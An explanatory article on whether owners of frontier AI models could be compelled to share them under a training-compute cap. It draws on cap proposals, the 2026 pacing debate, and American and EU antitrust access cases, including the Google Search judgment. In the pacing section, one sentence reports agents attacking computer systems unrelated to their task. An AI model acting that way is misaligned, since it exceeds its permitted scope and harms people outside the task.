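# Compulsory access to the most capable permitted AI models under a training cap

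## What compulsory access means under a training cap

Compulsory access is a legal duty on the owner of a product or facility to supply it to others, including rivals, on terms that a court or regulator oversees. Governments and courts have imposed such duties on the owners of railway terminals, telephone networks and patents. In artificial intelligence (AI), the duty would fall on an incumbent, a company that already holds one of the most capable models the law permits. It would benefit businesses, researchers and rival developers that want to use that model (access seekers).

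The duty matters most if the law also sets a training cap, a limit on the total computation that a developer may use to train one model. Supporters of caps want to keep AI from growing more powerful than people can control. As a side effect, a cap could protect whichever companies lead when it takes effect, because nobody could then overtake them by training a bigger model. Researchers have published several proposals for caps, and others have proposed access duties for AI, but no published scheme combines the two in detail. How they would work together has to be inferred from the separate proposals and from older industries.

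### What a cap limits

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set in stages. In pre-training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over trillions of fragments. Post-training then adjusts the same weights so that the model follows instructions, uses software tools and refuses some requests.

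Both stages run on specialised chips, and their size is usually measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit format. A thousand H100s running at half that speed would take about 23 days to perform 10^24 FLOP.

After training, the company serves the model by loading copies onto chips in a data centre, where they process customer requests and produce answers. Most business customers connect through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive replies, while the weights stay in the data centre. An outsider who wants the capability can rent it this way or train a comparable model.

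A training cap restricts only training. Unless another rule prevents it, the owner of a permitted model can run as many copies and serve as many customers as its chips allow.

Without a cap, a developer in fifth place can hope to pass the leader by spending more on computation. Under a cap, it has to rely on better data, better products and more efficient training methods, and incumbents have a head start in all three because they have more experience and more customers. But a cap can also work against the leader, which has to stop scaling while its followers catch up. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how close the leading model is to the limit.

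An at-cap model is trained up to the limit. Others may lawfully match it if they have the money, chips and know-how, so its holder can fairly tell an access seeker to build its own. A grandfathered model was trained above the limit before the limit took effect, and the law still allows its use. Its holder cannot fairly give the same answer, because the law now forbids others to train above the limit, however much they spend.

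### Proposed caps and their numbers

In *Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a high limit. Governments would cap the total computation behind any AI model's output, initially at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed at which a model runs, initially at 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Aguirre wants at least the United States and China to agree to the limits, and he expects the figures to change.

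Aguirre counts computation unusually broadly. The definitions in an appendix to Keep the Future Human include data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If the training data came from another AI model, the computation behind that model also counts, unless a human has since significantly changed that data. Because the cap applies to outputs, a model trained past 10^27 FLOP before the law took effect would violate the cap each time it answered a question. Under that wording, such models would be grandfathered only if legislators added an exception.

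A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, sets a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's figure. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Existing models would stay in use, but each further training run on them would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

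This draft would create grandfathered models at once. In the version published in 2026, Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A newcomer could use only a quarter or a fifth as much. Anyone can download the weights of these two models, so an access duty would add little for them. It would matter for models of similar or greater size whose owners kept the weights private.

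Better training methods might let a newcomer match a grandfathered model without exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at 10^24 FLOP to become more capable as methods improve, so they propose to restrict research on training methods as well. That restriction suits their purpose, but it would also narrow the main lawful way for newcomers to catch up. They list the loss of America's technological lead and costs to industry among the plan's drawbacks, and do not present it as a benefit to the leaders.

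Other proposals would give the strongest models to a public body. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, describes two examples. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, only a multinational consortium could develop models above 10^24 FLOP. Bilge's would reserve work above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory. Access to those models would presumably depend on the institution's charter, since there would be no private developer to compel.

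No training cap is in force in December 2026. Existing laws that set a computation threshold, such as the European Union's AI Act at 10^25 FLOP, impose extra duties on developers who cross it but do not ban crossing it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

### Four levels of access

Companies already supply models in several ways, and a duty to provide access could apply to any of them. The levels of access below are ordered from least to most.

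**API use.** The access seeker receives only the model's answers. The incumbent can record every request and reply, subject to any privacy terms it has accepted, and may learn a lot about what a rival is building. It usually charges by the amount of text that goes in and out. It can also slow a customer's service, swap in a different version of the model or close the account within minutes. A right to an API account would therefore be worth little without rules on price, quality and termination.

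With **fine-tuning**, the customer also supplies examples, and the provider trains the model further on them, usually on the provider's own computers. An insurer, for example, might get a version that handles claims well. The provider sees the training examples as well as the later requests, and can charge for both the training and the use. If the provider withdraws the service, the customer loses the adapted model but keeps its data.

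The MIRI draft's limit on further training would rarely constrain such a customer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, or fragment of text. Adapting a model of 100 billion weights on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^23 allowed.

**Permission to distill the model**, which means training a rival model on its outputs, leaves the access seeker with a model of its own. The incumbent can see and charge for the requests that produce the training data, and it can refuse further requests. But it cannot take back what the rival's model has already learned or see how that model is used afterwards.

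The value of this permission depends on how the cap counts computation. Under Aguirre's definitions, a grandfathered model's computation would also count toward any model trained on its unedited outputs, so the new model would exceed the cap. The MIRI draft counts only the operations in the new model's own training run, so a rival could lawfully train on a grandfathered model's outputs as long as that run stayed below 10^24 FLOP and, above 10^22 FLOP, used only methods on an approved list.

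Under a **weights licence**, the access seeker receives a copy of the model and runs it on chips it owns or rents. The incumbent cannot see how the model is used unless the contract requires reports or audits. A royalty based on volume depends on those reports, so a flat fee is easier to collect. The incumbent can legally end the licence, but a licensee that secretly keeps the file can still use the model, as can anyone who steals it.

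Hardware might restore some control. Aguirre describes chips that permit a set amount of use and then need a new authorisation, so withholding it switches the model off. A licence could require such chips, but this would protect the incumbent only as long as the weights could not run on other chips.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

The political argument in 2026 was mostly about pacing, which concerns the speed of AI development more than its final limit. In July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace the frontier" of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes the phrase to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability.

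In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make AI advance faster than people could understand it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei argued that an extra year or two of work on controlling AI systems could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then talks with authoritarian governments.

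The second step raises a problem under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn a deal among competitors to limit output without hearing its justification. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could fall under that rule. The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and penalties for defection, would also help to prove an illegal agreement. A statute requiring a pause would largely remove the difficulty, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy, but Felstead saw no sign that such a statute was imminent. By the same reasoning, a training cap imposed by law would spare the companies a collusion case, but it would leave open what to do about the market position it gave them.

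Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They allege that the companies' leaders agreed to a slowdown when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that the slowdown would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

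Most of the reaction in Washington was hostile. Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the exemption they sought as broad, unlike the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

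In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, rejected the request for an exemption as a ruse but proposed a structure for holding safety talks in the meantime. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

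The entrenchment charge extends beyond the waiver. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's worry is probably genuine but argues that every one of his proposals benefits Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. For example, the government would require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does. This is evidence about who gains, but it does not refute the safety argument, because a rule can reduce a real danger and still favour the company that proposed it. An access duty would be meant to address that situation.

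How far the charge of entrenchment holds depends on the rule. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause and outlined legislation. It would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a much stronger new model to develop later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and wants a longer period. Anthropic promised to try 14 days voluntarily, which Häggström (2026) dismissed as hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Whatever its value for safety, a waiting period does little to entrench any company, because it binds the one with the newest model first, expires, and leaves rivals free to train larger models.

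Another pacing rule would limit how a company divides its computation. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that research to make models more capable should take no more than 15% of it. In one of their examples, which has a slightly looser limit, that research falls from 64% of the total to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. That could leave incumbents with more capacity for access seekers. But unless small developers were exempt, the rule would be hard on a newcomer with no customers, which needs most of its chips for research.

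The proposal closest to a fixed training cap came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He suggested common limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text), that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judge a simple version useful but easy to game. Like a training cap, a perplexity limit would set a ceiling on the model itself, and it would also create grandfathered models if those already past the ceiling stayed in use. More efficient training would not help a newcomer match those models, because the limit would apply to the perplexity a model reached.

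## American essential-facilities cases, from railway terminals to Google Search

A company that could not get access to a grandfathered model might sue under existing American antitrust law instead of waiting for Congress to create an access duty. Its best-known argument would be the essential-facilities doctrine, under which the owner of an input that rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate may have to share it. The doctrine goes back to a 1912 railway case. Lower courts have occasionally applied it, but the Supreme Court has never endorsed it by name, and in 2004 the Court made such claims much harder to win.

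### The St. Louis crossings

In *The Essential Facilities Doctrine*, Maurer and Scotchmer describe the 1912 case United States v. Terminal Railroad Association. A group of railroads had jointly acquired two bridges and a ferry, previously operated separately, that were the only way to get trains across the Mississippi at St. Louis. Another railroad could physically have built a fourth crossing, but the cost would have been prohibitive for any one company.

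The Supreme Court had broken up Standard Oil a year earlier, and the obvious remedy was to separate the three crossings again. It hesitated because Albert Perkins, a railroad expert appointed by the government, argued that the terminals of a large city work best as a single system. So the Court ordered the owners to let any railroad become a joint owner, with the same benefits and burdens as the others, or use the crossings without a share, at charges as close as possible to those the owners paid. If the parties failed to agree on a plan, the Court would order the break-up.

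Joint use was feasible because the owning railroads already shared the crossings among themselves. They had told the Court that outsiders could use the crossings at the same charges, and the order required them to allow this. The terminal company also ran at cost. Its charges covered its fixed costs, operation and maintenance, and it had never paid a dividend.

Maurer and Scotchmer think this non-profit arrangement was crucial, although the Court did not stress it. If a facility's owners charge themselves and outsiders the same high price, the owners get their payments back as profit, while outsiders bear the cost. An AI incumbent could do this by charging its own chatbot division and outside developers the same inflated rate.

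The precedent is weaker for AI than it looks. The St. Louis owners were competitors who had combined facilities that once competed, and the Court found that this violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements, and section 2, which covers monopolisation. Some critics therefore regard it as an ordinary cartel case. A developer that trained its model alone has not combined with anyone, so cases about a single company's refusal to supply are a closer match.

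### Power lines, telephones and ski passes

Otter Tail was an electric utility in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When several towns wanted to take over local distribution, it refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other suppliers' power over its lines. In 1973 the Supreme Court held this to be unlawful monopolisation. The federal power regulator could order the utility to connect its lines to a town's system but not to carry another supplier's electricity, so the towns could get a full remedy only from the courts.

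MCI v. AT&T (1983) produced the test that lawyers still cite. MCI sold long-distance calls, but it needed AT&T's local networks to reach the people at each end, and AT&T refused some of the connections. A federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, ruled for MCI on this point. Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, sets out the four elements, all of which a plaintiff must prove:

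- A monopolist controls the essential facility.
- A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
- The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
- The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

On duplication, the Seventh Circuit cited the cost of wiring millions of homes and businesses a second time, and added that regulators would not have authorised such a wasteful network. The court therefore counted a legal barrier as well as an economic one. That reasoning would help a plaintiff barred by a training cap from building a comparable model.

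In Aspen Skiing (1985), the facility was a set of ski slopes. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Hovenkamp, 2022) describes how two competing resorts in Aspen, Colorado, sold a joint six-day pass for years, until the larger resort withdrew after a quarrel over the revenue. The larger resort also refused to sell its rival lift passes for a substitute package, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict against the larger resort. Refusing to sell to a rival at full price makes little commercial sense unless the seller expects to gain from the rival's decline.

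### How Trinko narrowed the duty

Verizon v. Trinko (2004) concerned the local telephone network in New York. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to rent parts of that network to competitors, and Verizon had failed to fill some of their orders. A law firm that bought telephone service from one of those competitors sued Verizon under the Sherman Act, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim.

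The Court was mainly concerned about incentives. Companies often build something expensive because they hope to be the only ones who have it. If the law makes them share, they have less reason to build, and so do rivals who can wait and use the result. The Court also doubted that judges were suited to supervising compulsory sharing. An order to share needs a price, a quantity and a standard of service, and somebody has to revise all three when conditions change.

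The Court's third argument was that an essential-facilities claim fails if a government agency has effective power to order access and set its terms. Federal and state telephone regulators already had that power over Verizon, so the doctrine would have served no purpose. The justices noted that they had never recognised the doctrine and saw no need to recognise or reject it in this case.

In Trinko, the Supreme Court treated the presence of a regulator as a reason to dismiss an essential-facilities claim. Nachbar points out that this clashes with the advice of Phillip Areeda, the doctrine's most influential critic, who in 1989 wanted courts to order sharing only when a regulator was available to supervise it.

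In Trinko, the Supreme Court left Aspen Skiing in place but treated it as close to the outer limit of liability. The Aspen resort had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, whereas Verizon had rented out parts of its network only because a statute required it. Since then, according to Hovenkamp, most federal appeals courts have required proof that plaintiffs can almost never provide.

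Under this distinction, an AI incumbent that sells API access and then cuts off a rival would be easier to sue than one that never let anybody use its model. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an incumbent that has never licensed its weights not to start.

### Whether courts should order access at all

Nachbar thinks judges are right to avoid the doctrine. Its four elements test whether a facility is essential, but not whether the refusal to share it was anticompetitive. Section 2 already prohibits anticompetitive refusals by monopolists, and the doctrine would also let plaintiffs win when they cannot explain how a refusal harmed competition.

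Kodak's refusal to sell copier parts to independent repair firms illustrates the problem with the four-element essential-facilities test. The firms needed the parts, had no other source and could easily have received them from Kodak, so meeting the test would have been enough to condemn the refusal. In the actual case, the Supreme Court considered Kodak's wider conduct, which would have been irrelevant to an essential-facilities claim.

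Nachbar objects on practical grounds that an access order works only when the need for access and what counts as access stay fairly stable. When American regulators made AT&T open its network to services other than telephone calls, they spent years defining the connections. An AI provider can change its models, software tools and usage limits several times a year, and each change might make an access order outdated. Nachbar would treat access as a possible remedy when a company has broken antitrust law in some other way, but would not treat denying access as a separate basis for liability.

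Hovenkamp also wants courts to leave many refusals alone, but argues that current law dismisses good cases along with bad ones. In the article's example, a company builds an expensive satellite network that brings internet service to rural homes. If it refuses to let another internet provider use the satellites, it protects its original monopoly. Hovenkamp calls this a primary refusal. If the company also sells internet telephone calls and blocks other calling services from its network, that is a secondary refusal, because it extends the monopoly into a neighbouring market that would otherwise be competitive.

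An order to share the satellites with another internet provider would reduce the profit that justified building them. Hovenkamp would therefore exempt primary refusals from antitrust law unless another body of law, such as patent law or regulation, denied the owner the right to exclude rivals. Secondary refusals would face roughly the test that courts apply to tying, which means making customers buy one product to get another. The plaintiff would have to show that the refusal had closed off an appreciable part of the neighbouring market.

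The distinction applies well to AI. A start-up that wants an incumbent's weights to sell a rival general-purpose model is challenging a primary refusal. A company whose legal-research software runs on the incumbent's API, and which loses access when the incumbent launches its own legal product, is challenging a secondary one. Hovenkamp's proposal would help the legal-research company, but the start-up would need another law, possibly the statute that created the cap.

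A cap also changes the argument that access duties discourage investment. The owner of a grandfathered model has already paid to train it, and the law bars anyone from training a larger one, so an access duty cannot discourage that investment. It could still discourage spending on post-training, security and cheaper ways to run the model. And if developers saw the duty coming, they might train fewer large models before the cap took effect. Under Trinko's reasoning that would be a harm, but many supporters of a cap would welcome it.

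### Applying the MCI test to capped models

App developers already use the essential-facilities argument when software platforms cut them off. *How Antitrust and Unfair Competition Laws Affect Platform Providers' Relationships With ISVs*, a note by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, describes a typical dispute in which a platform lets several outside apps connect to its API, buys the most successful one, and then raises prices or restricts access for the others. The firm notes that API contracts usually let the platform terminate without giving a reason, but that some courts have temporarily blocked platforms from cutting off access. A dispute over an AI model could begin the same way, and the result would depend heavily on whether the model was grandfathered or at the cap.

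The plaintiff would first have to prove a monopoly. Farella Braun + Martel read Alcoa, a 1945 federal appeals court decision, as requiring a market share of at least 65%. If three incumbents held grandfathered models of similar quality and each had a third of the sales, each would have only about half the required share. Courts generally do not add up the shares of companies that act independently. If the three had agreed with each other to refuse access, the plaintiff would have a section 1 case more like Terminal Railroad.

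The owner of a single grandfathered model far more capable than any model trained under the cap might well be a monopolist, provided that customers did not regard the smaller models as adequate substitutes. The owner of a model trained at the cap would seldom be one, because others could lawfully train models of the same size.

Good open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, weaken an essential-facilities claim on two elements. They give customers a substitute, which reduces the incumbent's market power, and they let a rival offer a service without duplicating the incumbent's model. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would both do this under the MIRI draft. The claim would survive only if the private model could do commercially important work that the open models could not.

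Of the doctrine's elements, a grandfathered model best fits the requirement that a rival be unable to reasonably duplicate the facility. The law forbids a rival to train a model with as much computation, much as regulators would have refused to let MCI build a second local network. However, the rival only needs to match the model's capability, which better training methods could let it do with less computation. If those methods cut the computation required by two-thirds each year, a newcomer limited to 10^24 FLOP could, after about 15 months, match a model that had used four times as much, and the facility would no longer be essential. The MIRI draft's limits on research into training methods would delay this and so strengthen the claim to access.

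Whether a rival could practically duplicate an at-cap model depends on the cost of training, and so on the cap. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 23 days on a thousand H100s and cost about $1.7 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, which a court would hardly call prohibitive. At the same rate, a run at Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP would cost $1.7 billion, before the cost of data, staff and failed experiments. Most businesses could not pay that, but large technology companies could, so a court might conclude that the facility is merely expensive to duplicate.

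The incumbent would also deny that it had refused access. If it sells API access to the public, an ordinary business customer can already use the model. A rival that wants the weights would have to persuade the court that the API is inadequate for its purposes. A customer might argue instead that a very high price or a slow connection amounts to a refusal. These arguments apply equally to grandfathered and at-cap models.

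Feasibility depends on the level of access. An incumbent that already runs an API can add customers, but only as many as its chips can serve, just as the St. Louis bridges could carry only so many trains. Copying the weights is technically easy, but the incumbent could object that it loses control over security and misuse. That objection would be strongest for a grandfathered model, because the law would treat new models of that size as too dangerous to train. If regulators had let the owner keep the model on condition that the weights stayed on its own computers, licensing the weights would not be feasible.

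So the test favours access mainly when one company owns a grandfathered model, keeps its weights private and has no close competitor. Even then, Trinko makes the claim hard to win. If the cap statute gave an agency effective power to order access, a court would probably dismiss the essential-facilities claim and send the plaintiff to the agency. If the statute gave nobody that power, the court would have to set prices and technical terms itself, which the Supreme Court told judges to avoid. A legislature that wants access under a cap would do better to require it in the statute.

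### The Google Search judgment

American courts still order access after finding an ordinary antitrust violation, as Nachbar recommends. The most detailed recent example is the search case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising by paying Apple, other browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers under exclusive contracts that made Google the default search engine.

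Those contracts brought Google far more queries than its rivals received. The queries produced data that improved its results, and better results attracted more users. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) justifies data sharing on the ground that Google should not keep this benefit of its illegal conduct.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated December 5, requires Google to supply four things to approved competitors:

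| | What Google must supply | Price | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index data | Each page's identifier and web address, known duplicates, when Google first saw and last visited it, a spam score and a device flag | Marginal cost | Within 30 days of a competitor's certification, unless the court allows longer |
| User data | Data from American users that Google uses to build or run two internal systems, GLUE and RankEmbed | Marginal cost | At least twice during the judgment |
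| Search results | Ranked results, query corrections, and map, image, video and similar content, through an API in real time | No worse than any other buyer of Google's search results receives | Five-year licence |
| Search text ads | Ads to show to the person who made the query | No worse than any other buyer of such ads receives | Five-year licence |

Google must give rivals data and, for a limited time, search results, but it does not have to hand over its algorithms, ranking signals or post-trained language models. The results licence resembles API access to an AI model, and the judgment contains nothing like a licence to a model's weights.

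The two price rules would work differently for an AI model. Marginal cost is the direct cost of supplying one more unit. For an API, that would include chips and electricity. For a copy of the weights, it would be close to zero, so the owner would recover none of its training costs. The rule for results and ads requires no cost calculation, because it uses the terms Google already gives other customers. It works only where such customers exist, so it could set a price for API access but not for weights that nobody has licensed.

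Under the judgment's equal-treatment standard, Google must give approved competitors the same speed and reliability as other buyers of its results, but it need not match the speed of its own search page. An incumbent under a similar rule could reserve its fastest service for its own AI products.

Other limits keep competitors from relying on Google indefinitely. They may use its results for at most 40% of their American queries in the first year, and that share falls over the five years so that they invest in their own search technology. The queries must come from human users in the United States, not machines. Google may also keep its usual restrictions on scraping, which stop competitors from collecting the results in bulk. Tapering access suits an uncapped market, where a rival can eventually build a full substitute. If the law forbids a substitute for a grandfathered model, as it might,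 a rival could still depend on that model when the supply ends.

To become a "Qualified Competitor", a company must offer, or be a potential entrant in, general search, search text ads or a generative AI product that answers a wide range of questions. It must meet data-security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in or with the search or search-ad markets. Google asked for annual recertification, warning that a company might qualify, then abandon its plans and misuse the data. The government called this red tape, but the judge agreed with Google. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no difficulty.

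AI companies qualify because chatbots now answer many of the questions people used to ask search engines. The judge also wanted to stop Google from extending its search dominance into AI. He did not require Google to give anyone access to Gemini, its AI model.

A five-member technical committee helps the government plaintiffs enforce the judgment. The federal government, a group of states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two by majority vote. The committee can question Google's staff, inspect its source code and investigate complaints, all at Google's expense. The judgment lasts six years from its effective date, February 3, 2026, unless the court extends it or ends it early.

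The court turned down several stronger measures. It refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to plan for a later sale of Android, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). It also declined to require screens on which users choose a search engine, or to ban all payments for default placement. Google does not have to share its advertising data, because the plaintiffs had not shown how that would increase competition. It may also still favour its own products, because the case had not established that this was illegal. The court's list of rejected measures, reproduced by Picker (2025) in *Antitrust*, also includes a general ban on retaliation against companies that complain. The court found that ban too vague to enforce.

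All these duties depend on the finding that Google broke the law. If a developer lawfully trained a large model before a cap took effect, a court could not impose a similar order on it merely because the cap had removed its competition.

### Appeal and implementation

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals on February 3.

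Setting up the committee took longer than the judgment's deadlines suggest. The court appointed the first three members on January 21, but they could not start full work until March 30, after negotiations over their service, confidentiality and indemnity agreements. In May, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) estimated that competitors would start to receive data and search results in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. That is about a year after the judgment, as the court had expected. A delay that long would use up most of the 15 months for which a grandfathered model kept its advantage in the earlier example.

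On May 7 the judge denied Google's request to pause the judgment, but left it free to ask again. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes his reasoning that sharing was still months away, so nobody could yet measure the harm. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* quotes him as writing that licence terms, privacy safeguards and the identity of the competitors were all "far from established". The government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, according to Courthouse News.

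The parties also argued over how much of the committee's work Google could see. The committee relies partly on confidential information from other companies, including Google's competitors. Google argued that it could not fairly contest the committee's recommendations without seeing the evidence behind them. May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that the judge said in June that Google deserved more information. An AI regulator would face the same problem if access seekers had to reveal their product plans to qualify.

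By late October, Google had told the trial court that the enforcers' proposed measures went beyond the court's remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

On appeal, Google wants the D.C. Circuit to overturn the monopoly finding, which would remove the basis for the sharing duties. It argues that it won its position through lawful competition. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that the enforcers want the court to uphold the finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The two sides jointly asked for oral argument as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

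## European access cases: Bronner, Android Auto and WhatsApp

In the European Union, refusing access can itself be illegal, whereas the search order against Google depended on a separate finding that the company had broken the law. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, meaning roughly enough market power to act independently of competitors. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, used to demand almost as much proof from those seeking access as American courts do. In 2025 it relaxed the test for platforms that their owners had built for outsiders to use, which arguably include AI models sold through an API.

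### Bronner and the newspaper round

Oscar Bronner's company published a small Austrian daily newspaper. A larger publisher, Mediaprint, ran the country's only nationwide home-delivery scheme and refused to carry Bronner's paper. In its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (1998), the European Court of Justice set out what a claimant in this position must prove:

- The service is indispensable to the claimant's business, with no actual or potential substitute.
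- The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the claimant in the market where it sells.
- The owner has no objective justification for refusing.

Bronner lost because it did not show that access to Mediaprint's delivery scheme was indispensable. The European Court of Justice observed that publishers could also use the post or sell through shops, and that no technical, legal or economic obstacle stopped anyone from starting another delivery scheme. Bronner objected that its circulation was too small to pay for one. The Court said Bronner would have to show that a second scheme would be unviable even for newspapers with a circulation comparable to that of the papers Mediaprint already delivered.

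The Bronner test makes it very hard to claim access to a model trained at the cap. A start-up could not rely on its own lack of money. Even for a $1.7 billion training run at Aguirre's limit, it would have to show that a company with as many customers as the incumbent could not recover the cost.

The training cap is a legal obstacle to building a rival to a grandfathered model, and the Court found no such obstacle in Bronner. But the Court accepted post and shop sales as substitutes for home delivery even though they suited some newspapers less well, so an incumbent could point to smaller or open-weight models that do the claimant's job tolerably well.

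### Extra conditions for intellectual property

A claimant has to prove more to get a licence to intellectual property, which could matter for a licence to model weights. José Zapata Sevilla's *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (2024) treats AI models as protected by intellectual property rights, but cites doubts about whether they meet the legal requirements of originality and authorship. API access is a service, so the ordinary Bronner conditions fit it better.

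The extra condition comes from Magill (1995). Broadcasters in Ireland and the United Kingdom each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and used copyright to stop an Irish publisher, Magill, from combining the listings in one magazine. The Court upheld an order to license the listings because the refusal had prevented a new product, a combined weekly guide, for which there was potential consumer demand.

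IMS Health (2004) concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 zones for reporting medicine sales. Drug companies had organised their own work around the zones, and a rival data supplier wanted to use them too. The Court held that such a claimant must meet all four conditions: the material is indispensable, the refusal would exclude all competition in a secondary market, the owner has no justification for refusing, and the claimant intends to offer something new rather than essentially duplicate what the owner already sells.

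In Microsoft (2007), makers of server software wanted technical information that would let their products work with Windows. A lower EU court, now called the General Court, held that a risk to *effective* competition was enough, so the claim could succeed even if a few rivals survived in niches. It also accepted that holding back technical development could harm consumers, so the claimant did not have to identify a specific new product. Zapata Sevilla regards this as a considerable relaxation of the earlier standard.

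Under the IMS Health version of the new-product test, a company that wanted an incumbent's weights to run another general-purpose chatbot would probably fail to win access. A company that wanted to adapt them for hospitals without an internet connection would have a better argument, provided that the incumbent offered nothing similar and no other model would do. The Microsoft judgment might help the chatbot company if the company could show that the refusal held back technical development.

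### Android Auto and the charging app

In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging points for electric cars. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. Google refused, saying at first that the only templates it had for developers to adapt were for media and messaging apps. Later it cited security and the need to ration the resources it spent on new templates. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

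The case would have been weak under Bronner because drivers could open JuicePass on their phones, and Google pointed out that they were increasingly using it, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025). The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) nevertheless supports the Italian authority's approach. If a dominant company developed a platform intending to let third parties use it, a claimant does not have to prove that the platform is indispensable. It may be enough that access would make the claimant's app more attractive and that the refusal could hinder competition.

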